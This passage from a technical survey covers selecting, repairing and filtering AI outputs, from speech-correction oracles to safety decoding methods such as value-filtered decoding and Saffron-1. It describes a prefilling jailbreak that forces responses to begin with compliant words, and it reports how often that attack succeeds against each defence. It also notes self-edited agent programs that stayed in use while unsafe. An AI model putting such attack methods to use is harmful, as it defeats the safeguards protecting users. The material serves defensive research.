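This was close to the easiest possible test, because the two safe sources overlapped completely and the third gave zero probability to every picture but its own. Even so, the system rejects a quarter of ordinary pictures. Only two thirds of the draws are ordinary, so each round succeeds half the time. With just 30 prompts, the result is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to 12%.

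Consensus sampling is still subject to the oracle ceiling, since it returns one of at most R draws. It can also widen the selection gap by rejecting an excellent response that only one of the models would have generated.

### Returning to an earlier program

Some systems have a fallback that is more useful than a refusal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied agents whose code a language model repeatedly rewrites to make it cheaper to run. The programs carry out requests that need permission, such as writing a file only inside an allowed folder. In each generation, the candidate pool consists of the current program and two edited versions, and a set of tests determines which may run.

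The researchers replayed 432 recorded pools with all 24 tests, and in 25 pools (5.8%) no program passed. The table shows what would have run next in those 25.

| Rule when no program passes | Unsafe | Otherwise incorrect | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current program | 14 | 11 | 0 |
| Return to the original program | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Under the first rule, the tests detected every failure, but the failed program kept running. The 14 unsafe cases came from three sequences of edits, all by a Qwen model, so they are repeated observations of a few failures. A separate comparison with two other editing models had the same outcome. The current program and both edits failed in 14 cases of that comparison, and returning to the original restored safety in all of them, while keeping the current program restored it in none.

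The original program was a good fallback because it did the whole job correctly and only used more resources to run. Adding it to every pool would raise the ceiling to 100%. A chat model has no equivalent fallback, since no stock response is acceptable for every prompt.

Falling back gives up some of the savings. In 288 longer runs, when no candidate passed the current checks, one rule returned to an earlier version that did. Every run ended with a correct program, and running costs fell by an average of 43.5%, not counting the cost of testing. A laxer rule used only half of the test categories for the first three generations and kept the current program after a rejection. It reduced costs by 60.9%, but only 193 of its runs ended with a correct program.

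An earlier program is a safe fallback only if it passes under current conditions. Zhang and colleagues changed the permission rules partway through 72 runs, then checked each run's most recent version that had passed all the old tests. That version was unsafe under the new rules in 20 runs and otherwise incorrect in 15, while the original program remained correct in all 72. In another experiment, a rule change broke every stored program in 24 runs, including the original. The only safe option was to pause until an edit passed the tests. An edit passed in the first generation in 23 runs and in the second generation in the remaining run.

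Out-of-date test results can also cause selection errors when a correct program is available. Ranking programs by their old scores left an unsafe program in use in 22 of 48 searches, although a correct one was in storage every time. Choosing by current test results put a correct program in use in all 48 searches, as judged by the same tests, but 6 of the 48 chosen programs were unsafe on new combinations of events.

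### Passing the request to another model

A chat service can also send a blocked request to a second generator. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has classifiers that flag requests with both legitimate and dangerous uses, and Claude Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests by default. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) reports how often this happened in its tests of coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

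Of 801 trials with Fable 5, 27.6% included at least one answer from Opus 4.8, and in 12.9% Opus 4.8 answered every request. Opus 4.8 handled 29.9% of all requests, and the agent received no sign of the switch. The study's scores for Fable 5 therefore describe the two models together. Anthropic's figure for the same benchmark is 20.9% of trials. The conditions differed, since two thirds of the study's trials ran under added security restrictions, but it is unclear whether that explains the difference.

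Switching models made no difference on one protein design task, which every Claude model in the study refused. Davidovich and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 was already handling all the requests in the Fable 5 trials of that task, and the trials still ended in a refusal. The refusal came back as an ordinary completed response, so nothing prompted the service to retry.

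## Writing an answer that was not in the list: speech correction and Verify-Repair-Reselect

When all the candidates are flawed, a system can also use them to write a new answer. The most thorough tests of this come from speech recognition, where researchers routinely report the oracle score of their candidate lists and can compare any new transcript with what the speaker said.

A speech recognizer turns a recording into text, and it can list its most probable transcripts in order. The usual measure of a transcript is its word error rate:

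word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the correct transcript.

The sentence "Think he really needs it he pursued" has seven words. A transcript that leaves out "Think" has one error, so its word error rate is 1/7, or 14.3%.

*Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) defines the n-best oracle as choosing the listed transcript closest to the correct one for each recording. A lower word error rate is better, so the ceiling on rerankers is a minimum error rate. Word error rate gives partial credit, as the F-score does in parsing.

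An oracle error rate depends on the list it is computed from. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026) reports an oracle error rate of 4.44% for lists of 16 transcripts and 3.53% for lists of 128 from the same recordings. A system that beats the oracle of a short list might still do worse than the oracle of a longer one.

### Recombining the words in the list

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *HyPoradise*, collected more than 334,000 candidate lists, each paired with the correct transcript. They used these pairs to train language models that read five candidates and write one transcript, which need not match any of the five. Systems at the time usually had a language model score the candidates and pick one.

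Their reason was that the rejected candidates contain useful words. In audiobook recordings, the recognizer's second choice had a lower error rate than its first only 14% of the time. But when the first choice had a word wrong, the second had the right word 34% of the time.

Suppose a caller says "book two flights to Denver", and the list contains "book to flights to Denver" and "book two flight to Denver". Each has one error in five words, so the n-best oracle has an error rate of 20%. Taking "two" from the second and "flights" from the first gives a perfect transcript.

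Chen and colleagues therefore report a second limit, the compositional oracle, which is the lowest error rate achievable with the words in the list. Like a packed forest, it covers combinations that no single candidate contains. In *N-best T5*, Ma, Gales and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of recombining candidates, using a difficult set of audiobook recordings. The oracle error rate was 4.66% for five candidates, 4.34% for ten, and 3.00% for a lattice, in which a path can cross from one candidate to another where their last few word fragments agree.

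A model that supplies its own words can go below both limits. In one recording about a Chinese oil company, the recognizer transcribed "Sinopec" as "xinnepec" in its first candidate and "xinepec" in its second. GPT-3.5 wrote "Sinopec", apparently inferring it from the sound and from a mention of China's petrochemical industry. It also wrote "petrochemical", as in the second candidate, instead of the first candidate's "petro chemical".

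### Where the written transcripts beat the oracle

The table shows error rates in percent for versions of LLaMA, an open language model, that Chen and colleagues trained on lists of this kind. (The Mandarin figure counts characters, and the mixed set counts Chinese characters and English words.)

| Test set | Recognizer's first choice | Written transcript | N-best oracle | Compositional oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
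| Business news | 4.5 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Air travel queries | 8.3 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| Speech in noisy places | 11.1 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| Accented English | 14.8 | 11.0 | 11.4 | 7.9 |
| Mixed Mandarin and English | 11.0 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 6.5 |
| TED talks | 8.5 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Telephone calls | 15.7 | 14.1 | 12.6 | 4.2 |
| BBC programmes | 10.1 | 8.8 | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| Mandarin | 6.3 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
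| Audiobooks, harder set | 3.7 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

The written transcripts beat the n-best oracle on the first five sets and fell short of it on the last five. They also fell short on an easier audiobook set, with an error rate of 1.7% against the oracle's 1.0%. On the BBC programmes, a smaller model, T5, did beat the oracle, with an error rate of 6.6%.

The result is hard to interpret for another set, interviews with speakers of African American English. The model's 19.2% is below the published oracle of 21.8%, but the recognizer's first choice scored 21.4%. An oracle can't do worse than a candidate on its own list, so one of the last two figures must be wrong or calculated differently.

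None of the written transcripts beat the compositional oracle on average. Recombining words from the list could therefore account for the whole improvement, even though the Sinopec example shows that new words sometimes helped. The researchers also used only five of the up to 60 candidates that the recognizer's search kept, so some of the "new" transcripts may have been among the discarded ones.

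Results were weaker without training. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 lists from a different recognizer for 11 test sets. GPT-3.5 never beat the n-best oracle without worked examples in the prompt, but with ten examples it beat the oracle on six of the 11 sets, including all four sets of accented speech.

### Over-correction

A model that writes freely can also damage a transcript that was already right. In the sentence about what "he really needs", the recognizer's top-ranked transcript was correct, but the trained LLaMA model removed "Think", probably because few sentences begin that way. The language model has no access to the recording, so it tends to replace unusual speech with more ordinary text.

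Early comparisons often favoured selection for this reason. Wang, Lu and Chen (2023), in *HypR*, gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT ten candidates and asked it to either pick one or write its own transcript. Across four test sets and two versions of the recognizer, writing did worse than picking in seven of eight comparisons, and worse than the recognizer's first choice in seven of eight. On TED talks, for example, the first choice had an error rate of 12.07%, picking reduced it to 11.67%, and writing raised it to 13.95%.

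Ma and colleagues found that restricting a trained model's output reduced its errors. On the harder audiobook set, the model had an error rate of 6.56% when it wrote freely from ten candidates, 6.31% when it had to return one of the ten, and 6.27% when it had to follow a path through the lattice. The restricted versions also used the recognizer's own scores, but the restriction reduced errors even without them.

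Telling the model which words the recognizer was sure of can help too. In *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025), plain correction by a language model left an error rate of 20.01% on one set of recordings of people with speech disorders. With the recognizer's confidence in the prompt, the rate was 10.58%.

GPT-5.1, a newer model, did much better when it wrote its own transcript than when it picked one from the list. Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, tested it on West Frisian, a language with about 400,000 speakers. The recognizer's first choices had an error rate of 13.5%, and an oracle that always picked the best of five candidates would have had 9.6%. GPT-5.1 reached 12.1% by picking and 8.9% by writing, with three worked examples in the prompt.

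Because the public sentences in that test might have been in GPT-5.1's training data, Hao and colleagues also recorded a storybook with no electronic version online and 100 newly written sentences. On these recordings, the first choices had an error rate of 21.1%, the oracle had 18.0%, and GPT-5.1's written transcripts had 13.8%. The test had only four speakers, but the margin is large.

For one of the public sentences, about an information evening, three words of the correct transcript appeared in none of the five candidates. GPT-5.1 wrote all three correctly, which it could not have done by only recombining words from the candidates.

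On the public sentences, GPT-5.1 fixed 1,751 errors, left 2,115 in place and introduced 422, about one new error for every four it fixed.

### The Recoverable Information Ratio and the Harmful Edit Rate

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition*, propose a measure for comparing such systems with the oracle. The Recoverable Information Ratio, ρ, is

ρ = (first choice's error rate − system's error rate) / (first choice's error rate − oracle's error rate).

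This is oracle-gap recovery, the measure used above for code and parsing, applied to error rates. A reranker can score at most 1, but a system that writes its own answer can score higher. Any system that raises the error rate scores below 0. For the public Frisian sentences, picking from the list scores (13.5 − 12.1)/(13.5 − 9.6), or 0.36, and writing a new answer scores (13.5 − 8.9)/(13.5 − 9.6), or 1.18.

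Yang and colleagues interpret a ratio above 1 as evidence that the corrected output contains words that were in no candidate. But recombination can also get below the n-best oracle, as the Denver example shows, so the ratio alone doesn't establish where the words came from.

Their second measure, the Harmful Edit Rate, is the share of a system's word edits that break a correct word. When an untrained language model corrected business news, 64% of its edits were harmful, and the error rate rose from 4.9% to 5.8%. By a similar count, about 19% of GPT-5.1's edits to the public Frisian sentences were harmful.

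To reduce harmful edits, Voice Memory gives the language model a short text file of rules for each type of speech. The model's weights stay fixed, and for each recording the model can rewrite the recognizer's first choice or leave it alone. A separate process reviews the model's successes and failures, proposes small changes to the file, and keeps a change only if it improves the score on held-out recordings. Most of the resulting rules limit editing, for instance by having the model keep the recognizer's word.

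With these rules, the Harmful Edit Rate on business news fell from 64% to 35%. The table gives error rates in percent for five of the nine test sets when the open model MiniMax-M3 writes the transcripts.

| Test set | First choice | N-best oracle | With Voice Memory | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air travel queries | 7.9 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 0.96 |
| Accented English | 15.4 | 11.3 | 13.0 | 0.59 |
| Business news | 4.9 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 0.48 |
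| TED talks | 4.1 | 2.9 | 4.2 | −0.09 |
| Audiobooks, easier set | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 | −0.11 |

None of MiniMax-M3's nine ratios exceeded 1. Yang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between the ratio and the first choice's error rate, but the nine pairs of figures in their table give only about 0.2.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did exceed a ratio of 1 on air travel queries, using a file of rules it had developed itself. The first choices had an error rate of 8.2%, the oracle 4.9% and Claude 3.9%, which gives a ratio of 4.3/3.3, or about 1.3 (1.28 from unrounded error rates). The sample had only 100 queries of around 11 words each, so Claude's one-point lead over the oracle is about 11 words. On business news, the same method gave Claude an error rate of 6.2%, worse than the first choices' 5.3%.

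Some of these gains come from matching the annotators' spelling. One published correction changes "meal code sb" to "meal code s b" because the reference transcript separates the letters. The change lowers the error rate, though most readers would consider both versions correct.

### Fusing several answers into one

The same idea works for chat models, where a language model reads several complete answers and writes a new one. Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2025) call this synthesis in *Compute as Teacher*. One answer may contain a correct intermediate step and another a useful check, and the new answer can use both. The synthesized answer differed from the majority answer on 5% to 15% of questions. On about 1% of questions, it was right even though every sampled answer was wrong.

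Fusion can also lose good material. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) had three models answer research questions and graded the answers against lists of criteria. When exactly one of the three answers met a criterion, the directly fused answer met it only 43.7% of the time. Adding a stage that organizes the claims, agreements and conflicts before fusing raised this to 51.1%. If only one of several answers about bleach warns against lemon juice, a fused answer could easily omit the warning.

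### How Verify-Repair-Reselect works

A judge that compares candidates usually learns something about what is wrong with each. In a method from September 2026 called Verify-Repair-Reselect, Tomihari and Ichikawa pass that information back to the generator. One language model does all the writing and judging, in six steps:

1. **Criteria.** Before it sees any candidates, the model derives criteria from the problem. Hard criteria, such as meeting the specification, apply to a whole dataset. Soft criteria are specific to the problem and only break near-ties.
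2. **Evidence.** The system gathers evidence about each candidate, such as whether a program compiles and passes the public tests. The model judges each criterion as satisfied, violated or unknown, and must cite the evidence. The system scores the candidates, compares the top two in both orders, and names a winner.
3. **Trigger.** The system returns the winner unless every candidate scores below 0.5 or at least three judgments on hard criteria came out as unknown.
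4. **New candidates.** If either condition holds, the model writes three more candidates. One repairs the winner, one repairs the runner-up, and one solves the problem from scratch by a new approach.
5. **Screening.** The system discards duplicates and invalid candidates, including any program that fails a public test.
6. **Reselection.** The survivors compete with the original winner under the original criteria. If there are no survivors, the original winner stands.

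The scoring in step 2 gives less weight to uncertain judgments. Suppose the model gives a hard criterion an 80% chance of being satisfied, 10% of being violated and 10% of being unknown. The judgment's weight is

w = (1 − 0.1) × (1 − H/log 3) ≈ 0.38,

where H is the entropy of the three probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. If the criterion's score starts at 0.5, the judgment adds w × log(0.8/0.1), or 0.78, to its log-odds, which raises the score to 0.69.

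A candidate's overall score is the product of its scores on the hard criteria. A candidate that scores 0.69 on each of three criteria gets only 0.32 overall, which is low enough to trigger a repair if no other candidate does better. Tomihari and Ichikawa treat these scores as a heuristic for ranking, since the judgments may overlap and aren't calibrated probabilities.

### Gains, losses and recovered problems

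Tomihari and Ichikawa compared Verify-Repair-Reselect with a selector that only ranks the original candidates. They used two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, on eight benchmarks. Verify-Repair-Reselect did better in nine of the 16 model-benchmark pairs, equally well in four and worse in three. The largest gain was 4.04 percentage points, for Qwen on graduate-level science questions. The three losses were between 0.27 and 0.61 points. These are single runs, so some of the small differences may be due to chance.

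The two methods also evaluate the original candidates differently, so the gains may not all come from new candidates. The published LiveCodeBench figures are detailed enough to separate the two effects. The benchmark has 1,055 programming problems, and each original list had five programs.

| | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a correct program in the first list | 938 | 840 |
| Solved among these | 920 | 832 |
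| Problems with no correct program in the first list | 117 | 215 |
| Solved among these | 18 | 7 |
| Total solved | 938 | 839 |
| Total solved by selection alone | 924 | 829 |

Gemma's net gain over selection was 14 problems. It solved 18 that no selector could have solved because the first list had no correct program, but it solved four fewer of the problems where the list did have one. Qwen's net gain was 10 problems, seven from the first group and three from the second.

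Gemma's total only matches the first list's oracle score, and Qwen's falls one problem short. On the air travel queries, Claude's ratio above 1 proved that it had gone beyond its lists. Gemma's ratio here is exactly 1, but a perfect reranker that wrote no code would also have a ratio of 1. An average can therefore hide both the recoveries and the correct programs that the system failed to return.

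### What the new candidates can and can't exceed

Verify-Repair-Reselect went past the ceiling of the first list on 25 problem-and-model combinations, but the enlarged set of candidates has a ceiling of its own. If the first list's miss rate is m, and the model writes an acceptable answer for a share g of the missed prompts, the ceiling of the enlarged set is

1 − m(1 − g).

For Gemma, m is 117/1,055, or 11.1%, and g is at least 18/117, or 15.4%. A perfect judge choosing among all the original and new programs would have solved at least 90.6% of the problems. The system solved 88.9%, leaving a selection gap of at least 1.7 points.

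Step 6 keeps only one of the original five programs, so the final judge can't choose any of the other four. If the first winner was wrong and a correct program ranked lower, the final set contains a correct program only if a repair produces one. The final set can therefore have a lower ceiling than the first list.

The writing model sets a further limit through g. If it can't solve a problem even when given the failed attempts and the judge's comments, the problem remains a blind spot. Feedback may raise or lower the chance of success on one attempt, depending on its quality. Here, the same model that made the mistake also had to diagnose it.

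Drawing three more samples would also have enlarged the list. The curve that Farinhas and colleagues fitted to short Python problems predicts that going from five programs to eight removes about 14% of the misses. Counting only repairs that survived the final selection, Gemma's removed 15.4% and Qwen's 3.3%. This comparison is rough because the curve comes from another model and easier problems. Tomihari and Ichikawa compare their method only with selection from the original five, so it is unclear whether repair beats plain resampling.

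### Repairing an unsafe response

A repaired response is new text, so the filter's verdict on the original doesn't apply to it, and the system has to filter it again. If the filter rejects advice to mix bleach with vinegar, for example, a rewriter might replace the vinegar with lemon juice, and the new answer would be just as dangerous.

New answers can also miss checks that the candidates went through. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system for solving visual puzzles whose judge may write its own solution if no candidate is right. The judge writes the grid directly, without code, so the system can't run the automatic check it uses for candidates, and errors in the grid may go undetected.

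A second pass through the same filter catches only the dangers that the filter can detect. Repeated rewriting also gives the filter more chances to wrongly accept an unsafe answer, as repeated sampling did in Redwood's system.

The filter's false alarms also matter, because rewriting could spoil responses that were acceptable from the start. Redwood's filters rejected about a quarter of harmless completions, and a rewriter would receive all of those along with the harmful ones. A safety version of the Harmful Edit Rate would count the spoiled responses, but it would need reliable labels for each response before and after the rewrite. A harmful edit can also do more damage here than in speech correction, where it usually spoils only one word, because a single wrong ingredient can make a whole cleaning recipe dangerous.

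Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyMem*, come closest to measuring this. Their system works on one response at a time:

1. An assessor judges whether the response is safe and, if it isn't, identifies the policies that it probably violates.
2. A rewriter gets the request, the response and the text of those policies, and writes a new version.
3. The same assessor judges the new version, and the rewriter tries again if it fails.
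4. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the system returns a refusal.

Two other language models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2, then rated the rewrites for safety, helpfulness and how much legitimate information they preserved. After one rewrite, 99.1% of responses passed the assessor, but the paper's joint success score was only 0.77. If joint success means doing well on all the ratings at once, more than a fifth of the rewrites passed the assessor but fell short on at least one rating.

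The high pass rate is partly a product of the training. The rewriter learned from its own revisions, and the training favoured those that this assessor rated as safe, so the rewriter may also have learned some of the assessor's mistakes. On ordinary responses, the assessor's average F-score for detecting unsafe ones was at most 0.89.

The experiment also does not compare rewriting with choosing from a list of candidates. It starts from one flagged response, and if that response really is unsafe, its ceiling is zero, so any acceptable rewrite exceeds it. None of the studies in this section uses human labels for both safety and usefulness to compare safety rewrites with the best of several fresh samples.

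## Checking safety during generation: value-filtered decoding and Saffron-1

Filtering, ranking and repair all start from finished responses. A system can also check the text as the model writes it and discard a bad passage without losing the good text before it.

Suppose a response has four segments, and the model writes each one safely with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The whole response is then safe with probability 0.3^4, or 0.81%.

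- Sixteen whole responses include a safe one with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0081)^16, or about 12%.
- A system that gets up to sixteen tries at each segment, and keeps the first safe one, completes a safe response with probability (1 − 0.7^16)^4, or about 99%.

With either system, the model writes at most 64 segments. The second system usually stops after about 13. Drawing whole responses until one is safe would take about 123 responses, or nearly 500 segments.

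The advantage of checking during generation grows quickly with length. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that writes D random binary digits, where only the string of all zeros is acceptable. Finding that string takes an average of D × 2^D digit draws if only whole strings are checked, and 2D if each digit is checked as it is drawn. For 20 digits, the averages are about 21 million draws and 40 draws.

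A common version of this idea is blockwise best-of-n, which draws several versions of the next block of text, keeps the one with the highest score, and continues from there. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) points out that this in effect scores an exponentially large number of full responses. With four blocks and sixteen versions of each, there are 65,536 possible combinations. In experiments reported in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), the blockwise method reached the same reward as ordinary best-of-n with up to ten times fewer candidates.

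### When the harm is in the combination

The 99% figure depends on the check recognizing harm in each segment separately. Suppose instead that every segment looks harmless alone, but only 30% of complete responses are safe. The check then accepts the first draw every time, so the system returns a safe response 30% of the time. A perfect judge reading sixteen whole responses would find a safe one 99.7% of the time.

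Checking each new segment together with the earlier text solves part of the problem. If the first paragraph recommends bleach and the third adds vinegar, a check that covers both can reject the third. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) makes a similar change to a commercial-style safety filter, replacing a classifier for user requests with one that reads the output in the context of the conversation. Human testers found two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries to the new system.

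Unfinished text can be harmless and still leave almost no safe way to continue. If a response says "Bleach works even better with a little acid, such as", sixteen tries at the next word will probably all be unsafe. Botta and colleagues therefore define an ideal check as one that accepts unfinished text only if some continuation would make the whole acceptable. That standard is too lenient for ordinary prose, because a model could nearly always add "but never do this". A more useful check would estimate how likely a safe ending is.

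Huang's parser computed each non-local feature as soon as all the pieces it needed were present. A safety check during generation also has to predict text that doesn't exist yet.

### Filtering tokens by their predicted outcome

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, use such a prediction to control each token, the word or word fragment that a model writes in one step. Their value function estimates the probability that the finished response will be safe if the model continues in its usual way. The method, published in May 2026, works as follows:

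1. Draw the next token from the model.
2. Estimate the value of the response so far, including that token.
3. If the value is at least a threshold c, keep the token and move on.
4. Otherwise, draw more tokens, up to K in total, and keep the first that reaches the threshold.
5. If none of the K tokens does, keep the one with the highest value.

Suppose three tokens are possible next, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their values are 0.95, 0.70 and 0.10. A threshold of 0.4 removes the third. The other two keep their relative proportions, so their probabilities become 0.625 and 0.375, and the average value rises from 0.71 to 0.86.

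If the values were exact, this filter would avoid dead ends. The value of unfinished text is the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by probability. If that value is at least the threshold c, at least one next token must keep it at or above c. A finished response has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't, so a response that never fell below the threshold is safe. The filter would then fail only if no opening token reached the threshold, or if the tokens that passed were so improbable that K draws missed them all.

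In practice, the values used for filtering are estimates. Einbinder and colleagues trained a small network to predict safety from the generator's internal activations, using 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 sampled responses each. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, labelled the responses as safe or unsafe. The researchers agreed with its labels on 256 of 280 examples.

### The bound on needless interventions

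An intervention is needless if the model's own response would have been safe. For exact values, Einbinder and colleagues prove that the share of safe responses that the filter disturbs is at most

c/(1 − c) × (1 − s)/s,

where s is the share of the model's own responses that are safe. (The paper writes the second factor as an average over prompts, which comes to the same thing.)

A counting argument shows why. Take 1,000 responses, of which 860 are safe, and a threshold of 0.3.

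1. Group the responses whose value ever drops below 0.3 by the text at which it first does.
2. By the definition of value, fewer than 30% of each group end safely, so each group has fewer than three safe responses for every seven unsafe ones.
3. There are only 140 unsafe responses altogether, so the groups contain at most 140 × 3/7 = 60 safe ones. That is 7% of the 860.

This argument fails when the values are estimates, so the researchers set the threshold by conformal risk control, the method SAFER uses for its filter. They take safe responses from a held-out set, record the lowest estimated value each one reaches, and choose the highest threshold that would disturb no more than a chosen share, α. With 860 safe responses and α = 25%, at most 214 may fall below the threshold. This limit holds however poor the estimates are, provided that new prompts resemble the held-out ones. Poorer estimates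 lead to a lower threshold, which catches fewer unsafe responses.

The guarantee protects good responses from the filter. It puts no limit on how many unsafe responses get through.

### Results, and what happens when no token passes

The table shows results on HH-RLHF, a public set of Anthropic's conversation data, with K = 40. Without the filter, 84% of responses were safe.

| Allowed needless interventions (α) | Safe | Helpful | Identical to the model's own response | Fallback needed |
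|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 1.5% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 4.5% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 9.5% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 68.0% |

At the 5% setting, the filter made no measurable difference to safety. At 65%, it removed about three quarters of the unsafe responses but changed more than two thirds of all responses.

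The helpfulness scores are hard to interpret because Einbinder and colleagues told the judge to count compliance with a criminal request as helpful and a safe alternative as unhelpful. Some of the drop from 50% to 42% therefore comes from the filter blocking harmful responses as intended, and the figures don't show how many responses were acceptable. The judge model also labelled the training data, so the value function may have learned the judge's mistakes.

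The researchers also tested an alternative method that raises the probability of high-value tokens without excluding any. On the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, where the unfiltered model was safe 76% of the time, value filtering reached 93.5% and the alternative reached 79.5%. But that comparison used the most aggressive setting tested for value filtering and the mildest for the alternative. On the other two datasets, value filtering led by 3 to 4 points.

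The last column of the table, the fallback rate, measures misses at the level of tokens. It appears to count responses in which, at least once, all K sampled tokens fell below the threshold. A larger K should reduce this rate quickly. If 5% of draws would pass at a given token, going from K = 10 to K = 80 lowers the chance of a miss there from 60% to under 2%. But at the strictest setting on HH-RLHF, the fallback rate was 70% with K = 10 and 71.5% with K = 80. In most of these cases, practically no token the model was likely to write could have passed.

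A token that misses the threshold isn't necessarily harmful, and between 93.5% and 96% of responses at this setting were still safe. Most likely, the threshold had risen above the values the network gives to many good openings. On the other two sets, the fallback rate never exceeded 10%.

Like Anthropic's ranking of 16 responses, the fallback always returns something, even if every option is bad. A more cautious system could abstain instead of using the fallback, but at the strictest setting it would have abstained on more than two thirds of the HH-RLHF prompts.

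### Mistakes about unfinished text

Einbinder and colleagues tested their network on separate quarters of each response. From the first quarter alone, it identified about 70% of the HH-RLHF responses that turned out to be unsafe, and it did about as well from the last quarter. On the BeaverTails dataset, it identified only 53% from the first quarter. Its estimated probabilities were also off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, so a threshold of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of a safe ending.

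The filter sometimes turned a safe response into an unsafe one. When asked about Molotov cocktails, the unfiltered model declined and suggested reading about the history of the term, but the filtered model began to describe the device partway through its refusal. This could not have happened with exact values. The network rejected a harmless token, then failed to reject the harmful ones that followed.

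Safety filters that check a response as it streams to the user face the same difficulty. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, describe a response that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could become a refusal, a textbook overview or a recipe. They tested their filter on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. After ordinary training, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly, because it had learned to judge the prompt rather than the response. Nearly 98% of the unsafe responses in its training data were harmful from the first token, so it could do well without using later tokens. A second round of training on responses built around these errors raised its average F-score on six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6.

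A filter with this fault might still stop many harmful responses, but it would be useless for steering generation. It would give every possible next token about the same score, because the prompt is the same for all of them.

Training on partial text helps filters judge unfinished responses. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) found that a detector trained on full responses was clearly less accurate on partial ones, while a purpose-built monitor caught over 80% of harmful responses within the first 30% of their tokens. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) train their filter on forecasts much like Einbinder's values. They have four language models each write four continuations of an unfinished text, then average a safety judge's scores. The largest version of the filter had an average F-score of 81.9 while reading token by token, compared with 80.4 for a filter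 trained to find the point where a response becomes unsafe. The best filter that read whole responses did slightly better, at 83.6.

### Saffron-1: when checking costs more than writing

The four-segment example counted only the text that the model writes, not the compute used by the checks. *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that this extra compute can cancel the advantage of checking during generation.

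The experiments tested defences against a prefilling attack, in which the attacker forces the response to begin with compliant words such as "Step 1: Prepare the content:" and the model continues from there. Llama 3 8B generated responses of at most 32 tokens, and Llama Guard 3 1B scored them. The experiments compared ordinary best-of-n with two methods that score unfinished text. Beam search keeps several partial responses and extends the most promising ones. Monte Carlo tree search explores a tree of possible continuations and uses the results to decide where to look next.

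With a budget of about 90 trillion arithmetic operations, the attack succeeded roughly 50% of the time against best-of-n, 70% against beam search and 80% against tree search. Qiu and colleagues attribute the differences to the number of calls to Llama Guard. Best-of-n calls it once for each finished response, but a search that compares K possible next tokens calls it K times at every step. They add that methods for maths problems can let the candidates vote on an answer, which doesn't work for open-ended requests.

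Exploring four continuations per partial response instead of two made beam search safer, reducing successful attacks from 78.1% to 56.2%, but it increased computation from 122 to 320 trillion operations. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 32 prompts. If that was the test size, the reported improvement from looking further ahead in tree search, from 90.6% to 87.5%, would be a difference of one prompt.

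Their own method, Saffron-1, is a beam search with a cheaper judge. They retrained Llama Guard so that one call predicts the safety score of every possible next token. Each step then has three parts:

1. For each of the N partial responses, list the tokens that the generator considers reasonably likely.
2. Look up the predicted safety of each one, using one call per partial response.
3. Keep the N extended responses with the highest predicted safety.

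The training data consist of 4 million scores that the original Llama Guard gave to unfinished responses. The retrained model learned only from the token that came next in each text, so its predictions for tokens that never appear in the data are arbitrary. Qiu and colleagues bar the search from using those tokens. They also store the computation for shared beginnings, so the model processes the first three words of "to make a cake" and "to make a plan" only once.

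The table shows how often the attack succeeded on two sets of harmful prompts when every defence had the same computing budget.

| Defence | HEx-PHI | Ai2 Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 66.0% |
| Tree search | 79.4% | 43.5% |
| Beam search | 75.8% | 41.5% |
| Best-of-n | 58.2% | 28.5% |
| Saffron-1 | 40.9% | 17.5% |

To bring the rate down to about 40% in the scaling test, Saffron-1 needed around 60 trillion operations and best-of-n around 190 trillion.

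Even so, the remaining failures fall slowly as the search widens. On HEx-PHI, the attack succeeded 82.7% of the time when the search kept one partial response and 33.6% when it kept 64, so each doubling removed an average of only about 14% of the remaining successes. The paper does not separate attacks where the search found no safe continuation from those where its judge scored a harmful one higher. A search that always pursues the highest score is also vulnerable to errors in that score, as best-of-n was with the Beaver reward model.

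Blockwise selection also did well in another comparison that accounted for the compute used by checking. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), choosing among four versions of every 16-token block gave higher rewards than choosing among 16 whole responses of 256 tokens. The blockwise system generated a quarter as much text and called its judge once per block, and the paper notes that such a judge can be much smaller than the generator. Saffron's baselines called a 1-billion-parameter model at every step to guide an 8-billion-parameter one, and the responses were so short that checking early could save little text. Whether early checking is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the system checks, how much compute each check takes, and how long the responses are.

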